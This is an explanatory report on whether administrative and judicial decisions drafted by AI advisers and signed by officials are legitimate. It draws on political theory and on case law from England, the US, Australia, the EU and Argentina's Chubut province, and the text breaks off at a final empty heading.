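# Can a decision be legitimate if an AI made it and a human announced it?

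## The question and the terms it needs

Governments now use artificial intelligence to prepare decisions. An AI system checks an application against the rules, recommends an answer and often drafts the letter. A civil servant, minister or judge then approves the result, and it goes out under their name. In this report, an "official" is anyone who holds the legal power to decide, and an "AI adviser" is a system that supplies the facts, options, recommendation or draft. A decision is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to acceptance and obedience, even from the people who lose by it. The question is whether a decision can be legitimate when an AI adviser worked it out and the official did little more than announce it.

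### The housing case

In a hypothetical case, a family of five has applied to a city for priority housing, which would move them near the front of the queue for a city-owned flat. An AI adviser recommends refusal, and the refusal letter is complete except for the housing officer's signature. The stated reason is that the family's present flat has enough bedrooms. The officer signs 60 such letters in a six-hour day, an average of six minutes per file.

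Six minutes is enough for some files. An application from someone who lives in another city can be decided at a glance. But someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through only 1,500 words in that time, perhaps three pages, and has no time left to think. Suppose this family's file is twelve pages long and includes a letter from the mother explaining that damp has made one of the bedrooms unusable. Reading it would take about 24 minutes, and reading sixty such files would take the officer four days. Whoever set the quota at 60 made it impossible for her to read them all, however conscientious she is.

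The city could organise this work in four ways:

1. The official decides alone. The officer reads the file, applies the rules and writes the letter herself.
2. The official decides with AI advice. She sees the recommendation, looks into whatever seems doubtful, and sends the letter only if she agrees with it. This is a hybrid decision.
3. The official only signs off. The AI adviser works out the answer and she approves it without really examining it, which is rubber-stamping.
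4. The system decides with no human. The letter goes out and nobody at the city sees it first.

Deciding with advice and merely signing off look identical on an organisation chart. The software, the signature and the letter are the same, and the only difference is what the officer does with her six minutes. She may well decide the fifth case of the morning and rubber-stamp the fifty-fifth. If she never changes anything, the families get the same answers they would have got without her. Rubber-stamped decisions cause so much trouble because they look like hybrid decisions but have the same content as automated ones.

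English planning offices use something close to this, for loft conversions and driveways instead of homes. Faculty, one of the companies building the tool, says in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* that it recommends that the planning officer accept an application, accept it with conditions or decline it, and that the officer can amend or overrule the recommendation. The tool also drafts the final report, including the rationale, according to its co-developer Google DeepMind (2026), which describes the officer as the final decision-maker who reviews every line. *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), from the ministry in charge, similarly presents the tool as support that frees planners for complex work. Trials began in May 2026 under an £8.2 million contract, with a national rollout planned from 2027 if results are good, according to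 the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). By the end of October, Larter and Thacker (2026) were reporting in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* that the tool, now called PlanAssist, cut assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%.

All of these accounts come from the people building or buying the tool, and they mostly describe its design. A design that lets the officer overrule the machine is equally consistent with a hybrid decision and with rubber-stamping. The 58% figure is also ambiguous, because officers may have saved the time on searching and typing or on thinking.

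### Legitimacy as a claim and as a fact

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, separates two senses of legitimacy with two questions: "Why do people put up with others' power over them? And should they?" Social scientists mostly study the first question and philosophers the second. A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a justified claim to acceptance. It is legitimate in the descriptive sense, also called perceived legitimacy, if people believe it has such a claim.

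The descriptive sense goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) argued that custom, personal advantage and loyalty aren't enough to hold a system of authority together; normally people must also believe that it is legitimate. For a sociologist, legitimacy is only the probability that people will have the appropriate attitudes and act on them. Weber sorted systems of authority by what the belief rests on: tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, or the legality of the rules. The authority of city housing offices rests on legality. Under that type, people owe obedience to an impersonal legal order, and they owe it to a particular official only because of the office she holds and only within that office's scope.

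That explains why the city wants the officer's signature at all. The family doesn't comply because she is wise. It complies because she is the housing officer, and the AI adviser, however good its analysis, holds no office. It is tempting to conclude that the right signature is therefore all a decision needs. But an office comes with duties as well as powers, and whether signing discharges a duty to decide is something Weber's scheme can't settle. (Courts and regulators have tests for it.)

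The normative sense needs some standard beyond people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two main families of views. On one, legitimacy is about when the state may use coercion. On the other, it distinguishes an authority that has the right to command from one that falsely claims a right to rule but has enough people go along with it.

In the housing case, a decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. The family reads a courteous letter with a name at the bottom, assumes that somebody weighed their situation, and accepts the refusal. If nobody did, the decision's perceived legitimacy rests on a mistake. In another version, the officer spends an hour on the file, applies the council's rules properly and explains the result with care, but the family, after years of broken promises from city hall, throws the letter away.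 That decision may be legitimate even though hardly anyone affected by it thinks so.

People may also submit to a decision that they neither believe is legitimate nor ought to accept. Weber noted that they may do so from "individual weakness and helplessness because there is no acceptable alternative". A family with three children and a damp flat might fail to appeal because they have no time or lawyer and don't know how. A city manager who points to the low number of appeals has therefore shown very little about what families believe or ought to accept.

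The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that legitimacy can't just consist in people believing in it. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". This middle position is useful for judging the rubber stamp. If the family believes a person ought to consider a case like theirs, and no person did, the refusal fails by the family's own standards even if they never find out.

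Legitimacy is also different from being right. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. The same distinction applies to a single letter. If the officer reads about the damp, misjudges how bad it is and refuses, the family has a good ground for appeal, but someone entitled to decide still made the decision. On Rawls's view, an audit proving that the AI adviser was right about the bedrooms would not settle whether the refusal was legitimate. Some theorists disagree and define legitimacy as a minimum of justice, so that a bad enough result would destroy it.

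### Input, throughput and output

Most later writers on where a rightful claim could come from start with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) wrote that arguments for legitimacy have to establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. So the family to consider is the one refused the flat, since the one that gets it needs no persuading. According to Scharpf (2009), shared beliefs about legitimacy help to secure "losers' consent", a phrase he borrows.

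Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that policies which cut into life, liberty, property or deeply held values need stronger justification than policies that leave most people better off and nobody much worse off. By that reasoning, an arrangement good enough for renewing parking permits may not be good enough for decisions about a family's home.

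Scharpf divides the arguments into two kinds, using Abraham Lincoln's words about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from affected people having a say, directly or through those they elect. In the housing case, the elected council wrote the priority rules after hearing from tenants, and tenants can vote the council out. Output legitimacy comes from good results, which here means that the flats go quickly to the families who need them most.

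In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt complained that theorists had left what happens between the two, inside the office, as a "black box". She calls what was missing throughput legitimacy, which comes from how the decision is made, including how open and fair the process is, what reasons are given, and who answers for it. Her criteria are efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. In the housing case, throughput legitimacy requires that someone take account of what the mother wrote in her letter about the damp, and that the refusal give a reason she can dispute. Input and throughput legitimacy together make up procedural legitimacy.

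Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, but their terms apply fairly well to a refusal letter. Input legitimacy takes a longer route here, from the voters to the council, then to the rules, then to the officer. An AI adviser can add a link to that chain without anyone noticing. Somebody had to decide how much weight to give damp relative to a spare bedroom. If the council left that open and the supplier's engineers decided it, then part of the housing policy comes from people whom no tenant elected, even when the officer is careful and has plenty of time.

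Rubber-stamping damages accountability. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, break accountability into stages in which someone provides information about what they did, others discuss it with them, and sanctions can follow for misconduct. The officer who gave the file six minutes can face sanctions, but when asked for information she can only repeat the letter. If the mother asks why the damp didn't count, the officer can't discuss it because she never considered it.

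The three kinds of legitimacy also show what a signature could add. Rubber-stamping and full automation apply the same council rules and give the same flats to the same families, so their input and output legitimacy are equal. Any legitimacy the signature adds must therefore be throughput legitimacy, and a signature given without examining the case adds only a named person to complain to. That is worth something, but much less than the letter implies.

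Theorists often suppose that input and output can offset one another, so that good results excuse thin participation and vice versa. Schmidt argues that throughput, the quality of the process, works differently. A good process doesn't make up for bad results or for people having no say, but an incompetent, biased or corrupt process casts doubt on everything else, however good the results. The claim is about governments at large, and mainly about public perceptions, so it's unclear how far it holds for one office and one letter.

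### Three questions in one

"Can a decision be legitimate if an AI made it and a human announced it?" combines three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

Whether the human decided is partly a question of fact, about those six minutes, and partly a question of law. To own a decision is to be able to give its reasons as one's own, to have been free to refuse it, and to answer for it afterwards. The housing officer answers for this decision, since her name is on the letter. Her freedom to refuse it is doubtful, because she may overrule the AI adviser whenever she likes but falls behind each time she does. She cannot give its reasons as her own, at least for this family. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) locates the difficulty in value judgements, because decision-support tools make it hard to attribute the values a decision reflects to any human.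 The letter reflects someone's view of how much damp a family should put up with, and that view is not obviously the officer's.

Who decided may not matter for a bedroom count, since any competent counter gets the same number. The damp is harder, because it takes judgement, and the family may feel entitled to another person's judgement. Surveys can measure how many people feel that way, which bears on perceived legitimacy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) warns more broadly that without justifications, identifiable authorship and a real chance of reconsideration, algorithmic rule becomes "governance by no one". But none of these conditions plainly requires a human to decide every file. A council could write the rules, publish the reasons and hear the appeals, and leave the first answer to a machine. The central issue in the second question is whether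 that is enough, or whether each family is owed a decision by a person.

If the human didn't decide, can good results make up for it? The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most favourable to the AI. He holds that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose the AI adviser gets 3 files in 100 wrong and the officer, working unaided and unhurried, gets 8 wrong. The officer's reason is to house the neediest families first, and with those error rates she would do it better by deferring to the AI. She therefore has grounds to follow the AI. It is less clear whether the family does, since they never had the job of allocating flats.

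De Jongh and Theuns (2017) take the opposite view in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*. They argue that strong performance makes a government desirable but does not change its democratic legitimacy. Scharpf takes a middle position, on which results count towards legitimacy but doing well on one dimension can't fully make up for what is missing on another. On his view, the five extra families in every hundred who get the right answer count in the system's favour, but the mother whose letter nobody read still has a complaint.

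## Establishing whether an official decided

Long before AI, people who lost out from a decision complained that the official named on the letter hadn't really made the decision. Ministers sign what their departments prepare, and council officers adopt consultants' reports. Courts developed several doctrines in response to these complaints, and data protection law has since added tests for decisions made by machines. These doctrines and tests raise six questions about the housing officer. They come from several legal systems, so only some would apply to a real city.

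### Did the signer hold the power to decide?

During the Second World War, British officials requisitioned a food factory. The power belonged to the Commissioners of Works, in practice one minister, but a civil servant had made the decision and signed the letter. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that the decision was still valid. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many powers to exercise in person, so civil servants exercise them under the minister's authority, and in law the civil servant's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for leaving a serious matter to someone too junior.

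A letter is not suspicious in itself because the person who signed it did none of the thinking. But the law sometimes requires a particular official to consider a case personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that a 1973 order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams was invalid because a junior minister had considered his case instead of the Secretary of State.

The Carltona principle covers ministers' departments. An English council has to delegate its powers expressly to a committee or an officer, and an AI adviser is neither. The principle probably can't extend to machines without legislation, since Lord Greene relied on responsible officials whom a minister selects and can be blamed for selecting. Parliaments that wanted computers to decide have tended to pass a law. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its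 operation. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a list of 29 Australian provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that let computers decide on an official's behalf.

The housing officer has the power to make this decision, assuming the city has delegated it to her. The AI adviser has no such power, so unless a statute says otherwise, the refusal is valid only if she made it.

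### Did she consider the case?

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. An examiner had taken the evidence, and an official standing in for the Secretary had heard the oral argument. The agents alleged that the Secretary signed the order without reading or hearing any of it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that the order could not stand if the allegation was true.

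Hughes didn't mean "hear" literally. Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, and the parties could argue in writing, but the person deciding had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified the result. On that view, the officer may use an AI adviser to sift the evidence and need not read all twelve pages of the family's file.

Omissions from the summary then become important. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the High Court of Australia set aside a minister's decision to grant land because the department's brief had left out a mining company's submissions, which the minister was bound to consider, even though the minister had not ignored them on purpose. By the same reasoning, if the AI adviser's summary of the family's file gives the number of bedrooms but leaves out the damp, the officer has not considered the damp, even if she studies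 every word.

The family would struggle to prove this. When the Morgan dispute went back for trial, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, read the agents' briefs and talked to staff. In 1938 the Supreme Court declined to examine how thoroughly he had done so, though it struck down the order because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a later round of the same litigation, Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Court that the Secretary should never have faced such questions, because courts must respect an administrator's deliberations as they respect a judge's. US courts now allow such questioning mainly where the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or where no formal findings explain the decision.

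Under the two rulings, an American official must consider the evidence but usually can't be asked whether she did, even though she is the person best placed to say. The family's lawyer would do better with facts that don't depend on anyone's thoughts, such as the quota of 60 letters and the times she opened and closed the file. Even those may be hard to get before a US court, which normally considers only the agency's official record.

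### Was she acting under dictation?

An official who has discretion over a decision must exercise it herself, even if someone else is more powerful or better informed. In the English case *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel out of farmland. The Minister of Housing had the power to allow it, but refused under a policy of never releasing such land while the Minister of Agriculture objected. Although nobody had ordered the Minister of Housing to refuse, the court quashed the refusal because the Minister of Agriculture had in substance made the decision.

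That makes the case useful for thinking about AI advice, since software can't give orders either. An official can submit to dictation by adopting a policy of deferring. If the city tells its officers to accept every recommendation that the system marks as high-confidence, it has done roughly what the Minister of Housing did, with a machine in place of the Minister of Agriculture.

The House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970) that an authority may follow a general policy as long as it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. The mother's letter about the damp is an example of something new. The officer may start from the recommendation, but she must be able to depart from it for a reason like that.

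On paper, the official can override the AI. Her quota makes that harder, but it would be a stretch to call a heavy workload dictation. Her position would be much worse if her manager required written reasons for every override and none for agreement, and then complained about the overrides.

### Did she reach a conclusion at all?

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich, an Australian who had filed four years of tax returns late, owed the tax office about A$1.16 million. About A$335,000 of that was interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive all of it. Ian Celantano, an officer with authority to act in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, handled the request. He and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December but understood their agreement differently. Celantano's note recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered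 hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

Celantano keyed some information into one of the office's hundreds of templates. The system produced and sent a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano never read it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including an estimated interest charge. The figure was about A$318,000 less than the account showed. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on the last day allowed.

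In February the tax office told Pintarich's accountant that it was still considering the interest. In May it refused most of the request and demanded another A$344,604.90. A year later, after two more rounds of letters, it granted a partial waiver. Pintarich went to court, arguing that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he couldn't waive more than A$75,000. Nobody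 else had considered it. There was therefore no decision in December 2014, and the later, less generous one stood.

The rule that a decision requires thought hurt Pintarich, the citizen it might seem to protect, because he needed a decision to exist. The tax office made him a promise without thinking, and that was why it didn't have to keep it. Worse, the case depended on whether Celantano had thought about the matter, which neither Pintarich nor his bank could have checked. In the Morgan litigation, the Court protected an official from questions when citizens wanted to prove that he hadn't thought, whereas in Pintarich the agency benefited from proving this about its own officer.

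At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to rely on contract or estoppel instead. He did, but all three agreed that it was too late, because the tax office would have run its case differently and might have brought other evidence. Estoppel can hold someone to a statement that another person has relied on. The ruling doesn't establish that a claim in contract or estoppel would fail if someone made it at the start.

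The majority accepted that the result might look unfair, but called the circumstances "quite unusual" and thought them unlikely to recur often. Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted this because so much government work already mixed human and automated steps. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a garbled version and signs it without checking, and who would not be allowed to disown it. A court order, too, is a decision even when it does not reflect what the judge intended, and the remedy is to correct it.

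Kerr's example of an outer limit was a tax demand issued by a dog catcher, which people may safely ignore. He also thought the idea that a decision needs a human mental process was becoming "an artefact of the past".

Kerr's approach seems better for anyone who has to rely on official letters. It would treat a thoughtless refusal as a decision too, but that would do the refused person little harm, because a court can still set aside a decision that was not properly considered. The majority's view prevailed, though. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, as Huggins reports, and a senior tax official later told senators that the office would take steps to make its automated letters reliable.

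Unlike Celantano, the housing officer knows that the letter is a refusal and means to refuse, which probably satisfies the majority's test. The judges set no minimum length for a mental process, so a glance at the recommendation followed by "fine, refuse" may be enough. In this family's case, the officer fails the more demanding test the trial judge described, in which the official turns her attention to the application and the reasons given for it.

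If she does fail, the refusal is not a decision and the family's application is still open, which is good for them. But if the AI adviser had mistakenly recommended offering them a flat, she had passed the letter unread, and the family had given notice on their old home, they would be in Pintarich's position.

### Did the machine's output settle the matter?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

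An organisation might try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU's data protection authorities rejected this in joint guidelines in 2017, which require a meaningful review, "not a token review".

In the leading court case, the firm being challenged conducted no review. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also maintained that it made no decisions itself, because its clients decided whether to lend.

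The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, rejected that defence. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the customer's protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

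The judges asked how much the score mattered to the outcome, not what the bank's loan officer thought, how long she spent, or whether she was allowed to lend anyway. For the city, the question is how often a refusal follows when the AI adviser recommends one. If one almost always does, the recommendation looks a lot like SCHUFA's score.

The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and much of the reasoning depended on that separation. A city that runs its own system can't claim that somebody else made the decision. The comparison is much closer if a supplier runs the system and keeps the weights secret.

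A harder problem with relying on frequency is that an officer who reads every file properly can have the same agreement rate as a colleague who reads nothing. She may agree with the AI adviser 97 times in 100 because it is right 97 times in 100. The ruling does not explain how to tell the two apart, because the outcome of the case did not depend on it.

If the recommendation counts as an automated decision, it is unlawful unless an exception applies. For public housing, the most promising exception is a law that authorises the system and protects applicants. Regulators enforce this rule. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The authority found those decisions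 fully automated, so the case doesn't settle how much human review would have been enough to stop them counting as automated.

The EU had not changed Article 22 by late October 2026. The European Commission had proposed changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but in March the digital rights group EDRi found that a compromise text circulating among member states appeared to drop them (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

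### Could she change the result, and did she examine it?

Britain has replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since 5 February 2026 and only to new decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Most automated decisions with significant effects are now lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. These limits could easily matter in housing, where a letter about damp may well mention a child's asthma.

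The new law also defines a "solely" automated decision as one where "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explained how it reads those words in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance gives refusing housing support as an example of a decision with legal effect, so the officer's letters are covered.

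The regulator lists five things that the human should do or have:

- **Review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome.** The officer sees the letter before it goes out, so the timing is right. An appeal afterwards would not count.
- **Be able to influence the outcome.** She can.
- **Have discretion and authority to alter the decision.** She has both, subject to whatever happens to officers who fall behind.
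- **Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.** This depends on whether anyone has told her that the AI adviser counts bedrooms without checking whether people can sleep in them.
- **Take into account the relevant data and factors.** For this family she didn't.

The list is not exhaustive, and the human should apply it every time. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The officer's involvement therefore has to be assessed separately for each of her sixty letters. She may be meaningfully involved in refusing the applicant who lives in another city but not in refusing this family ten minutes later. The ICO also wants a record of how the human took part. Neither designing the system nor merely entering data for it to process counts as involvement in its decisions, so a housing officer who did only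 what Celantano did would not help the city show that a human was involved.

The draft suggests that a system may not be making a decision of its own if it merely applies a rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. If the council has ruled that a family of five with three bedrooms gets no priority, a system that counts the bedrooms is arguably just applying the council's decision. But if the council hasn't ruled on whether a damp bedroom counts, a system that settles that question may be making a decision itself.

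A city that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law, but it then owes the applicant information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says that employers may choose between involving a human properly in recruitment decisions and automating them with these safeguards. If a city has the same choice, its worst option is to rubber-stamp the automated result and call it a human decision, because the applicant then gets neither a person's attention nor the safeguards meant to make up for its absence.

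The five criteria are still only a proposal. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *List of guidance in development* gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September. The statutory phrase is already binding law, however the final guidance interprets it.

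### Mind, weight and power

The tests differ in what they examine, and so in the evidence they call for and in what happens when the official fails.

| Test | What it turns on | Main evidence | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carltona and delegation | The signer's authority | Statutes and delegation schemes | No valid decision |
| Morgan | The official's mind | Her testimony, which US courts rarely allow | The order cannot stand |
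| Dictation | Her freedom to differ | Policies, instructions and stated reasons | A court can quash the decision |
| Pintarich (majority) | The official's mind | Her testimony | No decision exists |
| SCHUFA | The weight given to the machine | How often the outcome follows the output | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK test | Power to change the result, and its use in each case | Records of each review | The person is owed safeguards |

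The tests can give different results for the same officer. If she has the 24 minutes she needs, reads the mother's letter, decides that the damp is treatable and refuses, as the AI adviser recommended, then she made the decision under Morgan, Pintarich and the UK test. Under SCHUFA, the city might still have a problem if refusals nearly always follow the AI's recommendation, because her care doesn't change that rate much.

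Suppose she reads just as carefully, but reviews the letters the morning after the system sends them. Even if she reaches a firm conclusion of her own, under the UK draft she was not involved in the decision, because it had already taken effect. If instead she has full authority to refuse but signs in ten seconds, she has the power the UK test requires but has not used it.

What the official was thinking is the least reliable evidence for an outsider, though it is the most natural thing to ask about. She may not remember one file out of sixty, and either side may have a reason to want a particular answer. The weight given to the machine is easier to measure, but only across hundreds of cases, and the family has only one. The UK approach comes closest to the right question, provided that the city records each review as it happens. A ticked box confirming that she considered everything would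 not be enough, since ticking it would take no longer than signing. Telling a real review from a ticked box is a problem of measurement more than of law.

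## Establishing whether a judge decided

Judges normally have to publish reasons when they rule against someone, and a higher court can check them. This should make it easier to tell whether a judge made a decision than whether a housing officer did, but a chatbot can write pages of plausible legal reasons in seconds. A court that suspects a judge of using one can accept the reasons as the judge's own because the judge signed them, or it can ask how they were written. Two courts in the Argentine province of Chubut took different approaches in the same case.

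### The leftover line

In November 2023 somebody broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in Patagonia, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The prosecution relied mainly on footage from nearby cameras. A police officer said he recognised the defendant in it, and an expert compared the images with photographs of the man, his clothes and his car. Three defence witnesses said he was at work in another town. His lawyer asked the judge to disregard the footage and the expert's report, because the defence could not check any formal record of how the police copied the footage and the expert had dated the report five days after the examination was due to take place.

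The judge, sitting alone, rejected both objections in part IV of his judgment. On 4 June 2025 he sentenced the man to two years and six months in prison.

The defence appealed, and three judges of the criminal appeals chamber in Esquel read part IV to see how he had answered the objections. Just above its heading they found a line that the defence had not complained about: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

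Two months before the conviction, Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, issued rules on judges' use of generative AI in *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025). Judges may use it to help with drafting and summarising, but may never delegate a decision to it. They must review whatever it produces before it enters a case, and protect personal data, for example by removing names. The rules do not expressly require a judge to disclose in the judgment that AI helped to write it.

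### Why the chamber annulled the conviction

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), all three appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel voted to annul the judgment. They did not object to AI as such. Judge Zacchino wrote that the stray line could not void the judgment by itself, since the rules permit such tools. The chamber was more troubled that the judge had used AI in Part IV, which dealt with the attempt to exclude the two main pieces of evidence. Whoever worked out the answer there had decided a point on which the conviction depended.

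The judgment did not identify the tool or what the judge had typed into it. "Re-edited" could mean that he wrote the reasons and asked a chatbot to smooth the prose, or that he pasted in the objections and asked for an answer. "Without citations" suggested that sources a reader might have checked had been removed. He signed the page with the chatbot's remark still on it, so he either did not review the output or reviewed it poorly.

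Chubut's constitution requires reasoned judgments, and its procedure code forbids judges to substitute dogmatic assertions for reasons. Judge Dal Verme held that reasons of unknown authorship are no better than dogmatic assertions, because a convicted man cannot properly contest them. He asked, for instance, whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether that had affected its assessment of the evidence.

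This rested on the principle of the "natural judge", which entitles a defendant to a judge appointed by law before the events in question. If the chatbot had decided part IV, the defendant had not had such a judge. Judge Estefanía also cited a provision that invalidates acts a judge has delegated to subordinate staff.

Dal Verme searched the record of the verdict the judge had first given aloud for a way to save the judgment, but the judge had said only that the evidence was valid, not why. The chamber would not answer the objections itself, because the defendant would then have had no second court to review the answer. It ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred the first judge's conduct to the Superior Tribunal. Estefanía admitted that the chamber would never have found out without the leftover line.

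### Why the high court reversed

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, revoked the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court began with the procedure code, which allows annulment only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm, so uncertainty about how a judge produced a decision is not enough.

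The Tribunal then separated deliberation from reasons. It counted consulting treatises and precedents, exchanging ideas with scholars and using tools as part of how judges deliberate. Deliberation matters in law only once the judge publishes reasons, and an appeal court reviews whether those reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent. A judge must therefore give the parties good reasons but need not list the materials behind them. The code makes deliberation secret, and the Tribunal thought that forcing judges to account for what they had consulted would threaten their independence. Since the Morgan litigation, US courts have protected administrators from questions on similar grounds.

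The Tribunal insisted that its AI rules bind every judge, but held that breaking them does not create a new ground for annulment. It also held that a chatbot's involvement and a gap in the record do not prove that the chatbot replaced the judge's deliberation. In its view, the chamber should have accepted the reasons as the judge's own and reviewed them, as the defence had asked. It sent the case back for three different appeal judges to do so.

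### Who should bear the doubt

Both courts agreed that a judge may not hand over the decision, but they disagreed about what follows when nobody can tell whether he did. The chamber treated the doubt as a reason not to uphold the judgment, while the Tribunal resolved it against the party seeking annulment.

The Tribunal's approach has much in its favour. In part IV, the judge answered the complaint about dates by saying that experts often finish a report some days after the examination, and that the defence had not explained what harm the gap did. An appeal court can test this reasoning without knowing who wrote it, because its quality doesn't depend on its author.

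The chamber's approach is hard to reconcile with how courts work. Clerks have long drafted judgments for judges to sign, as Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) points out in *Copiar y pegar*, and nobody seriously claims that this deprives a defendant of the natural judge. Unlike a chatbot, a clerk is a court employee who knows the file and can be questioned and disciplined. For Giammalva Bonfigli, these differences matter because they make it possible to check that the judge supervised the draft. On this view, whether anyone can verify the judge's critical control matters more than who typed the text.

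By that standard, the chamber's method is also weak, because it detects carelessness rather than delegation. A more careful judge could have handed the chatbot the whole case and avoided detection by deleting one line.

Still, the chamber had more than a suspicion, because the signed judgment contained a chatbot's remark. The Tribunal said that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling, but it did not explain how the remark could have remained under such control.

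Part IV also wrongly describes the footage as "presented and reproduced" when, as Zacchino noted, the prosecution never played it at the trial. The judge had presided over that trial and was well placed to know. Nobody can say whether the mistake was his or the chatbot's. But the mistake is in the published reasons, so even under the Tribunal's approach the new appeal judges could weigh it if it falls within the defence's complaints.

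Not every failure will be that visible. Zacchino quoted the legal scholar Fernando Díaz Cantón's argument that judges reason more carefully when they know they will have to justify their conclusions. For most of legal history, a coherent set of reasons was decent evidence that somebody had thought about the case, but a chatbot can now produce one without anyone having done so. This problem is most serious where the reasons depend on something readers can't see, such as why the judge disbelieved the three witnesses who placed the defendant in another town. A fluent paragraph on their credibility would look much the same whether the judge wrote it after watching them testify or a chatbot generated it from a prompt.

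The requirement of concrete harm is also hard to meet. To show that delegation harmed him, a defendant would need to know what the judge delegated, but deliberations are secret. Pintarich faced a similar difficulty with the Australian tax office.

A sensible compromise would be to presume that signed reasons are the judge's own, and to expect an explanation from the judge only if something in the judgment itself raises doubt. Most judgments, including those that clerks drafted, would never require an explanation, but this one would have.

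### Asking when the judge made up their mind

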